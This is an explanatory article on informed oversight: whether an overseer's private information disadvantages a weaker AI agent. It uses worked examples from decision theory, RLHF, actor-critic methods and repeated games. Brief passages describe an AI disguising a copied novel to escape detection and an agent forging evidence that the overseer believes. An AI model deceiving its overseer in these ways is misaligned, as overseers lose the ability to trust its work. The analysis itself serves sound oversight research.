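# Does an overseer's private information disadvantage a less capable agent?

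## What does it mean to be disadvantaged by information one cannot see?

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions. During training, and often afterwards, an overseer judges those actions. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system, and it may score the agent's actions, correct them or demonstrate better ones. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the overseer's score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The overseer often knows things that the agent cannot find out, such as how an earlier case ended, what the user really wanted, or what a second set of measurements showed. Information is private when one party can base its choices on it and the other cannot. Whether the overseer's private information disadvantages the agent depends on incentives as much as on knowledge, and the question matters most when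 the agent is also the less capable of the two.

The question comes from work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano was developing proposals in which a strong overseer trains a weaker but faster agent. Many copies of that agent then help to form a stronger overseer, which trains the next agent, so the overseer is stronger than the agent it trains in every round. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) credit Christiano with the idea of an "approval-directed" agent, one that takes the actions a human would rate highly. They point out that the idea depends on a "smarter" party being able to oversee a "simpler" one adequately when given time to deliberate.

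*Informed oversight*, an entry on the mathematics and alignment reference site Arbital, describes the same situation in symbols. A strong agent B with a utility function U oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y), and B wants to set rewards that lead A to try its best to maximize U. Most of the early discussion was about what B might not know about A. Christiano also considered the reverse case, in which B knows more than A, and argued that this need not undermine A's incentives, because A can average over what it does not know.

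### One choice and a hidden state

The issue arises even in a single decision, where an agent picks an action a with value f(a), and an overseer who knows more than the agent about that value evaluates the action. Economists have long had a standard way to model the agent's side. *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* (Green and Stokey, 1978) describes a decision maker who faces an unknown parameter, has fixed prior probabilities over its possible values, and chooses an action to maximise expected utility after receiving some information.

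Let the unknown parameter be a state of the world, which is G with probability 0.6 and H with probability 0.4. Only the overseer sees which. The agent knows the probabilities and the payoffs of three plans:

| Plan | Value in G (0.6) | Value in H (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Plan C is the agent's best effort, meaning the action with the highest expected value given only what the agent knows and can do. An overseer who sees the state would never choose C, because A is better in G and B is better in H. If the agent could also see the state, it would choose A in G and B in H, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. This is the informed benchmark, the expected value the agent would reach if it had the overseer's information as well as its own.

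### What it is to know more

Conditional expectation connects the 7 with the 9.2. It is the average of a quantity over the worlds that are still possible given what one knows, with each world weighted by its probability. For plan A it is 10 given G and 0 given H, and for someone who doesn't know which holds, it is the overall average of 6. These three numbers differ only because they are based on different information about the same plan.

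Information can be pictured as a partition, which sorts all possible worlds into cells. A party learns which cell contains the actual world but cannot tell apart the worlds inside that cell. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) illustrates this with six possible outcomes, numbered like the faces of a die. A report of "low" or "high" sorts them into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while a report of "odd" or "even" sorts them into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Someone who sees the number itself has six cells of one outcome each and can work out both reports. Someone who hears only the first report cannot work out the second, and vice versa, so neither listener knows more than the other. Someone who hears both can narrow the outcome to one of the cells {1, 3}, {2}, {4, 6} and {5}.

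In many pairs of parties, as with those two listeners, each knows something the other does not. An overseer who is better informed than the agent meets a stronger condition, because they can work out everything the agent observes, and more. Each of the agent's cells is then a union of the overseer's cells. The running example meets this condition trivially, because the agent has a single cell {G, H} and the overseer has {G} and {H}. An overseer who saw the state but missed a measurement the agent had taken would not meet it.

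Real signals also contain errors, which can be modelled as garbling. A garbling is a signal made by adding randomness unrelated to the state to another signal. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes it as independent of the state conditional on the original signal, so someone who knows the original learns nothing more about the state from the garbled version. Suppose a messenger sees the state but reports it correctly to the agent only 80 per cent of the time. When the agent hears "G", its probability for G rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and plan A becomes its best choice, with an expected value of about 8.6. When it hears "H", its probability for G falls to about 0.27. Plan B would then bring about 6.4, so the agent stays with C and its 7. Averaged over both reports, the agent expects 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7, or 7.88, which is better than having no messenger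 and worse than seeing the state.

That ordering does not depend on the payoffs chosen here. The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. As *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it, one signal is a garbling of another exactly when any Bayesian decision maker, in every decision problem about that state, can do at least as well in expectation with the original. (A Bayesian decision maker is one who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected utility.)

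Cells can also represent garbled signals if a "world" includes the signal's random errors as well as the state. *Informational Substitutes* does this by attaching independent randomness to each signal, which reduces noisy cases to deterministic ones. An overseer who sees the state but not the errors has a signal at least as useful as the agent's for any decision about the state, but still cannot tell which report the agent received. So Blackwell's ranking is more permissive than the condition for being better informed.

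### Falling short, being misdirected, losing

Calling the agent disadvantaged may mean only that it does worse than it would if it knew what the overseer knows. In the example, the agent expects 7 and an informed agent would expect 9.2, a shortfall of 2.2. But the overseer doesn't cause this shortfall, because the agent would still choose C and expect 7 if nobody could see the state.

Another complaint is that the overseer's scoring leads the agent away from the best plan it could choose, and here the overseer is responsible. Suppose the overseer gives one point if the agent's plan is the best one for the actual state, and nothing otherwise. Plan A is best with probability 0.6, plan B with probability 0.4, and plan C never. An agent trained to collect points will choose A, and the expected value of its choice drops from 7 to 6. If the overseer instead gives as many points as the plan is worth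 in the actual state, the expected scores for A, B and C become 6, 4.4 and 7, so the agent has good reason to choose C. The agent and the overseer know the same things under both rules, and only the scoring differs. Christiano's claim about averaging concerns this kind of disadvantage. It implies that the agent will have a reason to choose C, but not that it can get the 9.2 it could expect if it saw the state.

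The agent is worse off when it and the overseer want opposite things, as in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose the agent offers an even bet of one unit that the state is G. Against a player who cannot see the state and always accepts, it expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units. An overseer who sees the state accepts only when it is H, so the agent wins nothing in G, loses a unit in H, and expects to lose 0.4 units. It would do better not to offer the bet. Here, unlike with the shortfall, it matters a great deal that somebody else knows the state, because the agent loses the expected gain of 0.2 even though its own information is the same in both cases.

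*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) extends Blackwell's method of ranking signals from a single decision maker to two players with opposed interests. Overseers and agents seldom have strictly opposed interests, but some training arrangements come close. Taylor and colleagues discuss one in which a second system tries to distinguish the agent's answers from a human's, while the agent trains to fool it.

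### Lacking information and lacking ability

An agent can also do badly because it cannot do certain things, and "less capable" covers this as well as ignorance. Removing plans from the agent's reach in the example shows the difference. Without plan C, its best effort is A, worth 6, while the informed benchmark stays at 9.2 because an informed agent would not use C. Without plan B, its best effort is still C at 7, but the benchmark falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. In both cases, telling the agent the state would lift it from its best effort to the benchmark but would not restore the missing plan.

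The more capable party can also be the less informed one. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels and is, by many measures, much less intelligent than a human. It can still copy an existing novel and disguise the copy with a simple rewriting scheme. A human would see the theft at once by comparing the two books, but one who has only the new book and searches for matching text may never find the source. The human is more capable, but the system has private information about where its text came from. Taylor and colleagues cite Christiano's point that greater intelligence is not sufficient for oversight, since some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

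A stronger overseer may still lack information that the weaker agent has. According to Arbital, this is because the agent may have thoughts while selecting its action that the overseer does not. One attempted remedy on the same page is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes along with the action. The overseer could then use everything the agent knows, but only if it understood something about how the agent's mind is built.

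The distinction between information and ability is blurry for logical facts, which follow from data that both parties already have but take computation to discover. For example, the digits of a large number determine whether it is prime, but an agent with no time to run the test is in much the same position as one waiting for someone to tell it the answer.

### What the hidden information is about

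Private information can be irrelevant to the agent's task, central to it, or relevant only because of what somebody is going to do.

Noise is private information that is independent of how good any action is. If the overseer tosses a coin before grading and the agent does not see the result, the agent lacks information, but that information is irrelevant to whether plan A, B or C is best.

Value-relevant information changes which action is best. The state in the example is value-relevant because it decides between A and B for anyone who can see it. It could be a fact about the world, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time, or about what is wanted, such as whether the user prefers a short answer to a thorough one, and the arithmetic would be the same. A clue about the state, however, may not be value-relevant. Plan C remains the best effort for every probability of G between 1/6 and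 0.7. A messenger who was right only 55 per cent of the time would move the agent's probability from 0.6 to about 0.65 or about 0.55, so the agent would choose C whatever it heard. Value-relevance also depends on the available actions. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* notes that comparing information structures would be meaningless if the set of choices had only one member. Some facts are neither noise nor value-relevant. For example, a fact that added three units to the value of all three plans would change how good they are but not which one is best.

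Behaviour-predicting information can concern either the overseer's behaviour or the agent's. An agent whose task is to imitate the overseer needs to predict the overseer's choices, so any private information that drives those choices makes the task harder. In a game where the two are opponents, the overseer benefits from predicting the agent, for instance by knowing its program, its past moves or the random numbers it is about to use.

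A fact can be more than one kind of information, depending on what the agent has to do. The state is value-relevant for an agent that wants a good plan, and behaviour-predicting for an imitator, since the overseer would choose A in G and B in H. Suppose the overseer uses the coin to decide between two equally good plans. The coin is still noise for an agent scored on the value of its own plan, but an agent that must match the overseer's choice needs to know how it landed, because only the coin determines that choice.

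## Does the overseer's private information change what the agent should do?

Christiano claimed in a February 2016 post, *Adequate oversight*, that an agent makes its best effort when it maximises the evaluation it expects from a better-informed overseer. This averaging argument rests on the law of iterated expectations, a theorem of probability theory.

Let e₀ stand for everything the overseer knows when grading, and e₁ for everything the agent knows when acting. Assume for now that the overseer and the agent have a common prior, so they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same evidence.

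1. The overseer grades an action a with an honest estimate of its value, E[f(a) | e₀]. The bar means "given".
2. The agent does not know e₀, so it cannot foresee the grade. It can still average over the grades it might get. That average is E[ E[f(a) | e₀] | e₁ ], the agent's expectation of the overseer's estimate.
3. A better-informed overseer's evidence e₀ includes e₁. The law of iterated expectations then applies: the average of someone's finer estimates, weighted by how likely each one is given what you know, is your own coarser estimate. The quantity in step 2 therefore equals E[f(a) | e₁].
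4. So the action with the highest expected grade is also the action with the highest expected value given what the agent knows, which is its best effort.

This works even if the overseer does not know the truth. Suppose that in the example with plans A, B and C, the overseer hears only the messenger who reports the state correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the agent hears nothing.

| Plan | Grade after report "G" (0.56) | Grade after report "H" (0.44) | Agent's expected grade |
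|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.57 | 2.73 | 6 |
| B | 2.86 | 6.36 | 4.4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The overseer never gives plan A a 6, and sometimes grades it on a false report. But the expected grades still equal the agent's own estimates, and the agent chooses C. In *The informed oversight problem*, a post from March 2016, Christiano wrote that the overseer's extra knowledge "doesn't change the optimization problem". His claim is about which action has the highest expected grade. Individual grades will still surprise the agent, and the agent will still do worse than the informed benchmark.

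### Knowing as much is not enough

Step 3 fails if the agent knows something that the overseer does not. Suppose each has a messenger who is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and the agent's messenger says "G". The agent then values plan A at about 8.6. It expects the overseer's messenger to say "G" with probability 0.71, giving A a grade of 8.57, and "H" with probability 0.29, giving A a grade of 2.73. The expected grade for A is about 6.9, just below the 7 for C, so the agent chooses C and gives up 1.6 units by its own estimate, even though the overseer's evidence, while different, is as good as the agent's.

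The argument works if the overseer is better informed, though it doesn't strictly require this. If the overseer's messenger were right 90 per cent of the time, the expected grade for A would be about 7.6 and the agent would choose A again, even though the overseer still hadn't heard the agent's report. The Arbital entry requires the grade to be an "efficient" estimate of value relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict whether the grade will be too high or too low. Facts that the agent discovers by thinking can break this condition even when the overseer is smarter.

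The same issue has come up in practical reinforcement learning. Actor-critic methods train two components together: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Training shifts the actor's behaviour along the policy gradient, a direction that depends on the critic's estimates. In the asymmetric version, engineers give the critic information during training that the actor will never have, such as the true state of a simulator. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, proved that the policy gradient stays the same when the critic sees the actor's history of observations and actions plus any signal that depends on the state. As in step 3, their proof averages the informed critic's values over the hidden signal, given the history, and recovers the values an uninformed critic would have.

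The critic has to see the history as well as the signal. Some early designs gave it only the state, and researchers later proved that such critics produce biased gradients, as *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) recounts. Even when the critic sees the whole state, it needs the history because the actor's later choices, and therefore the reward still to come, depend on what the actor has observed. Researchers fixed the problem by giving the critic both the state and the history.

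The theorem of Ebi and colleagues concerns exact values, which real critics only approximate. Within that limit, they argue that the choice of signal mainly affects how noisy the value estimates are, and that a good signal can make learning easier. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals performed as well as or better than the full state.

### Different starting beliefs

An agent and an overseer may also disagree about what the same evidence implies. Let P₁ stand for the agent's probabilities and E₀ for expectations that use the overseer's. The overseer's grade is now E₀[f(a) | e₀], but the agent can only use its own probabilities to forecast what the overseer will know. It therefore chooses the action that maximises

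Σ P₁(e₀ | e₁) × E₀[f(a) | e₀],

where the sum runs over everything the overseer might turn out to know. The first factor is the agent's forecast of the overseer's evidence. The second is the overseer's view of how good the action is, given that evidence. Because the two factors come from different priors, the law of iterated expectations no longer reduces the sum to the agent's own estimate, and in general it isn't the overseer's estimate either.

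Christiano thought this hybrid was acceptable, and there is a reasonable case for it. The agent's beliefs are used only to predict which evidence the overseer will receive, and the overseer's beliefs determine what that evidence implies about value. If the two disagree about what is good, the overseer's view prevails, which is the purpose of having an overseer. An agent that predicts badly will also choose badly under almost any arrangement that lets it make the choice.

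How much each party's beliefs affect the grade the agent expects depends on how much the overseer learns. If the overseer learns nothing, every grade is the overseer's prior estimate, so the agent's beliefs about the state have no effect. The overseer's prior has no effect if the overseer learns the state exactly. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, explain this second case with two people, Anne and Bob, who have different priors. If Bob consults a source that always reveals the truth, Anne expects his belief afterwards to equal her own prior on average, because she uses that prior to predict what the source will reveal. For sources that reveal only part of the truth, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under some conditions on how the beliefs and signals are ordered, Anne expects a more informative source to bring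 Bob's estimate closer to hers.

This matters when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Suppose G has probability 0.6, as the overseer believes, but the agent gives it probability q. If the overseer will see the state, the agent expects a grade of 10q for plan A, 8 − 6q for plan B and 7 for plan C. As before, the agent chooses C for any q between 1/6 and 0.7, so its estimate can be well off 0.6 and it will still choose the best plan. At q = 0.1, however, it expects 7.4 from plan B and chooses B over C, although B is actually worth 4.4 and C is worth 7.

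If the overseer instead hears only the messenger who is right 80 per cent of the time, the same agent, still at q = 0.1, expects the overseer's probability for G to average about 0.42. It therefore expects grades of about 4.2 for A, 5.5 for B and 7 for C, and it chooses C. The agent decides better with this less informed overseer because the overseer's sound prior still has some weight in the grades. An overseer who sees the state grades each case more accurately but leaves the agent to rely on its own bad forecast. Thousands of grades on similar cases would correct this by teaching the agent that plan B averages 4.4, but in a rare or novel case it has no such record.

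The formula also assumes that the agent can forecast the overseer's reactions, which people do only moderately well. Agranov and Detkova asked participants to predict how someone else would revise a belief about a factual statement, given that person's prior and the accuracy of their source. When both had the same prior, participants expected no systematic shift in either direction, as the averaging argument requires. When the priors differed, they correctly expected the other person to move towards the participant's view, but they predicted nearly the same shift whether or not the source was accurate. An agent that did the same would underestimate how far an overseer who sees the state will move from their prior. At q = 0.1 it might then choose plan C after all, because the two errors offset each other. The participants were human, so the size of the effect in AI agents is unknown.

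### Grades that are not proportional to value

The argument also requires the reward to be a linear function of the overseer's estimate. Doubling every grade or adding five points to each doesn't change the agent's choice, but squaring the grades does. If the overseer sees the state and rewards the square of a plan's value, the expected rewards for A, B and C are 60, 28 and 49, so the agent chooses A.

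Squaring would not change the agent's choice if the overseer knew only what the agent knows. The overseer would then estimate the plans at 6, 4.4 and 7, the squares would be 36, about 19 and 49, and C would still get the highest reward. With equal information, any rule that gives a higher reward for a higher estimate leaves the best plan unchanged. When the overseer has private information, a nonlinear rule like squaring can change which action has the highest expected reward, so here the extra knowledge does change the optimization problem.

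The earlier rule that rewards only the plan that is best in hindsight, and so leads the agent to switch from plan C to plan A, is an extreme case of this. An overseer who knows only what the agent knows could apply the rule "reward the best plan" and reward C every time. An overseer who sees the state will correctly find a better plan than C in every case, but the agent can act on those judgments only by betting on the likelier state.

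Something close to this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to these comparisons, and train the chatbot to score highly on it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people's preferences depend on a "hidden context" that the reward model does not receive as input, the usual fitting method ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. In the running example, an overseer who sees the state would prefer A in 60 per cent of its comparisons with the other two plans, C in 50 per cent and B in 40 per cent, so the reward model would rank A first.

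More comparisons would not help. Suppose plan A were worth 20 in state G instead of 10. Its expected value would be 12, making it the best choice. But the overseer would still prefer A in G and rank it last in H, so the comparisons would not change. No method that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Numerical ratings avoid the problem, because fitting them by least squares recovers the expected value. Comparisons also give the right order if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every option. That condition fails here, because the state changes A's value by ten units and C's by none.

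Comparisons favour the gamble here, but they can also favour the safe option. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while one at 0.8 or above was worth either double its number or nothing, with equal chances. Every option's expected value therefore equalled its number. But the utilities learned from comparisons followed the Borda count, which by their definition is about 0.9 for an option just below 0.8 and about 0.45 for one just above. This reward model would therefore steer an agent away from gambles that had a higher expected value than the safe options.

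Christiano has proposed comparisons in which the overseer also states how much better one action is than another, which restores linearity. Plan A is 3 units better than C in state G and 7 units worse in state H, so its average advantage over C is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1, and the agent should choose C.

### Actions that change what the overseer learns

So far the overseer's evidence has not depended on what the agent does. In practice, an agent may be able to attach a report to its work, run a test in front of the overseer, or leave something out. If the two share a prior, and the overseer remains better informed and allows for the agent's influence on the evidence, the law of iterated expectations holds for each action separately. The agent then cannot raise its expected grade by giving the overseer information or withholding it.

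The overseer's private information can change what the agent should do if the two have different priors. Suppose the overseer gives G probability 0.6 and will not learn the state unless the agent gives up 1.5 units for a report that reveals it. The agent gives G probability 0.9. Without the report, the overseer will give plan A a 6. With it, the agent expects 0.9 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.5, which is more than the 7 for plan C, so it chooses A and gets the report. Neither of them considers this the best option, because the agent values A without the report at 9, while the overseer values A with the report at only 4.5 and would prefer C. The agent still chooses it because it expects the evidence to persuade the overseer. Kartik and colleagues apply their theorem to situations like this, including voluntary testing and costly signalling.

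Forged evidence is a simpler failure. If the agent can make the report read "G" regardless of the state, and the overseer believes it, plan A always gets the highest rating. The overseer is then no longer better informed, since only the agent knows that the report is false.

### A reward that is right "for all that the agent can tell"

A reward that perfectly captures what people want is probably out of reach, but Christiano argues that a weaker target may be just as good, namely a reward that captures our preferences "for all that the agent can tell". He means that when two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent cannot predict which we would prefer. As stated, this condition is slightly too weak, because the exact negative of value would also satisfy it. A higher expected reward must also go with a higher expected value, given what the agent knows. The best-in-hindsight rule fails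 this requirement, because the agent can work out that plan C is better than plan A but will earn less reward.

A reward can meet the target and still be wrong in every actual case. Suppose plan A has a side effect that the overseer cannot detect, and that is equally likely to add 3 units to A's value or subtract 3, whatever the state. Every grade for A is then off by 3. An agent that knows nothing about the side effect still values A at 6 and C at 7, and the grades correctly lead it to C. But an agent that can tell the side effect will be good values A at 9. It still expects a grade of 6 for A, so the grades lead it to C, even though A is better.

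## How much is the missing information worth?

The hidden state is worth 2.2 to the agent, the difference between its 7 and the informed benchmark of 9.2. This is also the most the agent should give up to see the state before choosing. Less reliable signals are worth less. The messenger who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.88, and one who is right only 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing. The value is never negative for an agent acting alone, since it can ignore a report and choose as it would have without one.

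### Comparing two signals

By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is worth at least as much as another in every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a third equivalent condition, which is that anyone with the first signal can carry out every strategy the second makes possible.

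Half of the proof is easy, because someone who has the original signal can add the noise themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the garbled version. For the other half, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* uses a geometric argument. The strategies available with the original signal form a convex set. If another signal is not a garbling of the original, it allows some strategy outside that set, and a plane separates that strategy from the set. The plane's coefficients then serve as the payoffs of a decision problem in which the other signal gives a higher expected payoff.

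Many pairs of signals fail the condition in both directions. Suppose a laboratory test comes back positive in half of the cases where the state is G, and never where it is H. A positive result proves G, which the 80 per cent messenger cannot do. But a negative result lowers the probability of G only to 3/7, while a report of "H" from the messenger lowers it to 3/11. With all three plans available, the test is worth 0.90 and the messenger 0.88. Without plan C, the order reverses. An agent with no signal would choose A and expect 6. The test would add 0.8 to that, and the messenger would add 1.6.

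### A ceiling on the shortfall

So nobody can read the agent's shortfall off the overseer's signal alone. The amount of information in the signal does set a ceiling, however. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, derives the ceiling for algorithms that must decide which computation to run next, but the argument covers any single decision whose payoffs span a range R:

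1. Let V(p) be the expected value of the best plan for someone whose probabilities are p. The value of a signal is the average, over its possible reports, of how much V rises when the report changes p.
2. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any one event. If a report moves the agent's beliefs by a distance d, the expected value of each plan changes by at most R × d. The value of the best plan therefore changes by at most R × d too.
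3. Pinsker's inequality says that d is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the new beliefs are from the old.
4. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The average of D over all reports is the mutual information I, so the signal is worth at most R × √(I/2).

An overseer who sees the state has −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats of information about it. The payoffs run from 0 to 10, so this information is worth at most 10 × √(0.673/2), or about 5.8.

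| What the agent lacks | Information (nats) | Ceiling | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger, 55 per cent reliable | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Messenger, 80 per cent reliable | 0.186 | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| The state itself | 0.673 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

The ceiling is well above the actual value in every row, but no general formula based on R and I could be much lower. Suppose an agent wins R units for calling a fair coin correctly, and a tip on the result is right 51 per cent of the time. The tip contains only about 0.0002 nats, yet it raises the agent's expected winnings by 0.01R, which is almost exactly the ceiling. The ceiling is proportional to the square root of the information, so dividing the information by 100 divides the ceiling by only 10. An overseer who knows only slightly more than the agent could therefore still do noticeably better if the options look almost equally good to the agent.

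Plan C is the best of the three plans for any probability of G between 1/6 and 0.7, so information helps only as far as it pushes the agent's probability out of that range. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) uses this distance to derive a sharper general bound on the value of information, but here we can calculate the value exactly. Seeing G raises the probability to 1, which is 0.3 above the range. Plan A's advantage over plan C grows by 10 per unit of probability above the range, so the agent gains 10 × 0.3 = 3. Seeing H lowers the probability to 0, which is 1/6 below the range. Plan B's advantage over plan C grows by 6 per unit below it, so the agent gains 6 × 1/6 = 1. The average gain is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2.

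A larger amount of information about one thing can also be worth far less than a smaller amount about another. Tuisov constructs a choice between learning one of two facts. If we fill in numbers, the first fact could be the result of a fair coin toss, with a loss of 0.01 for a wrong guess. The second could be true with probability 0.1, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. The first contains one bit of information and the second less than half a bit, but learning the first reduces the expected loss by 0.005, while learning the second reduces it by 0.1, twenty times as much.

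### When information and value are the same thing

For some tasks, the value of a signal equals the amount of information it carries. One example is forecasting under a logarithmic penalty, where the agent states a probability for each state and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Tuisov shows that a signal reduces the agent's expected penalty in this task by exactly I.

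Gambling with reinvested winnings is another. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while he can still bet at the original odds. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, he bets everything and doubles his capital each time. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, betting everything still maximises his expected capital, but the first false report ruins him. Kelly showed that the gambler should instead bet 60 per cent of his capital on the reported winner. In the long run, his capital then grows by about 21 per cent per game, or 0.278 doublings, which matches the 0.278 bits of mutual information between report and result.

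The wire still adds I to the gambler's growth rate when the odds are unfair, provided the bookmaker takes no cut. The equality fails if the gambler can't reinvest his winnings. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and no use of his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on the reported winner, and the wire is worth 60 cents a week to him, just under the square-root formula's ceiling of 62 cents. Even with reinvestment, the result depends on the kind of bet. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) extends Kelly's result to tips that arrive over time, and finds that for stock portfolios the information is only an upper bound on the extra growth.

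In control theory, a similar limit applies to a controller that tries to make a system's state more predictable. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd measured unpredictability by entropy and proved that a controller that gathers I bits of information by observing the system can remove at most I more bits of entropy than the best controller that acts without observing it.

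Their simplest example is a system that is in state 0 or 1, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without seeing the state, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty at all. If it sees the state, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so that the system always ends at 0. This removes exactly as much entropy as the controller observed. If the controller could also reset the system to 0 from either state, it would not need to see the state. The value of seeing the state therefore depends on the best action available without it, just as the safe plan C makes the hidden state worth less in the choice of plans. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that low entropy is not the same as success. A controller that always drove the system to 1 would remove just as much entropy, even if everyone wanted a 0. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021),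 Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other convex cost functions.

### An overseer who plays against the agent

When the overseer and the agent are opponents, the agent's loss depends on what the overseer can do with the information, and the overseer may have to reveal it to use it. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents their basic examples, and the two simplest give opposite answers.

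Both games have two equally likely states, and only the overseer knows which one holds. The overseer chooses Top or Bottom, and the agent chooses Left or Right. In the first game, the agent pays the overseer one unit if the state is 1 and they choose Top and Left, or if the state is 2 and they choose Bottom and Right. Otherwise nobody pays.

If neither party knew the state, each would do best to toss a fair coin, and the agent would lose 1/4 on average. An informed overseer who plays only once chooses Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. Whichever column the agent picks, it loses in one of the two states, so its expected loss is 1/2. The information is therefore worth 1/4 to the overseer and increases the agent's expected loss by the same amount.

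Now suppose the overseer and the agent play the same game repeatedly, with the state fixed and each seeing the other's moves. If the overseer uses the information in the first round, the agent can work out the state and avoid paying in every later round. If the overseer instead tosses a coin in every round, it collects 1/4 per round, the same as it would without knowing the state. When the game repeats forever, the information is worth nothing per round. In a game of known length, the overseer can toss the coin until the last round and use the information then, when the agent can no longer react. Over ten rounds, this raises the average from 0.25 to 0.275. Renault's general bound implies that the average in a game of T rounds can exceed 1/4 by at most 1/√T.

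In the second game, the overseer pays the agent one unit in the cases where the agent paid before. If neither knew the state, the overseer would pay 1/4 on average. An informed overseer plays Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, and never pays. The agent learns the state from the first move, but this does not help it, because neither of its columns brings a payment against the overseer's row. The information is therefore worth 1/4 per round, however long the game lasts.

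### How much the overseer should reveal

Aumann and Maschler proved a theorem that covers both games. Let p be the agent's current probability for state 1, and let u(p) be the average that the overseer can secure per round by playing as if it did not know the state. In the first game u(p) = p(1 − p), which is dome-shaped, and in the second u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is bowl-shaped. Both are 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, where the agent is certain of the state.

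When the overseer's moves depend on the state, the agent's probability changes. By the law of iterated expectations, the agent's possible new probabilities must average to its original one. Within that limit, the overseer can produce any spread of probabilities by choosing how strongly its moves depend on the state. If it then stops using its information, it gets u at the agent's new probability. So it does best by picking the spread with the highest average u. As a function of p, this best average is the smallest concave function on or above u, called the concavification of u, or cav u.

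By the theorem, the overseer can secure exactly cav u(p) per round in the long run. It cannot keep gaining by revealing information forever, because the agent's probability can move only a limited amount in total before it settles. From then on, the overseer's moves hardly depend on the state. In the first game, the graph of u is a dome, which is already concave, so the overseer should reveal nothing and accept 1/4. In the second game, the graph is a bowl, and the smallest concave function above it is the straight line joining its ends, so the overseer should reveal everything and get 0 instead of −1/4.

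In some games the overseer does best by revealing part of what it knows. Renault gives one in which the agent has three columns and pays the overseer these amounts:

| Overseer's row | State 1: Left, Middle, Right | State 2: Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

If the overseer reveals the state, the agent plays Middle in state 1 and Left in state 2, and loses nothing. If the overseer reveals nothing, the agent plays Right, and its gains and losses cancel. But suppose the overseer picks one row at the start and keeps to it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. An agent that sees Top gives state 1 a probability of 3/4. It then loses 3 per round on average if it plays Left, and 1 if it plays Middle or Right. The same is true after Bottom, with the states swapped and Left and Middle swapped, so the agent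 loses at least 1 per round on average, however long the game lasts.

The agent's average payment per round in the three games is:

| Game | Overseer ignorant | Overseer informed, one round | Overseer informed, endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Second | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent can hold the overseer to these long-run figures without guessing the overseer's strategy. In the first game, it can track what its average loss so far would be if the state were 1 and what it would be if the state were 2. A second theorem of Blackwell's, on games with several payoffs at once, gives a rule for choosing columns that pushes both averages down to 1/4 or below, so that limit holds whichever state is real.

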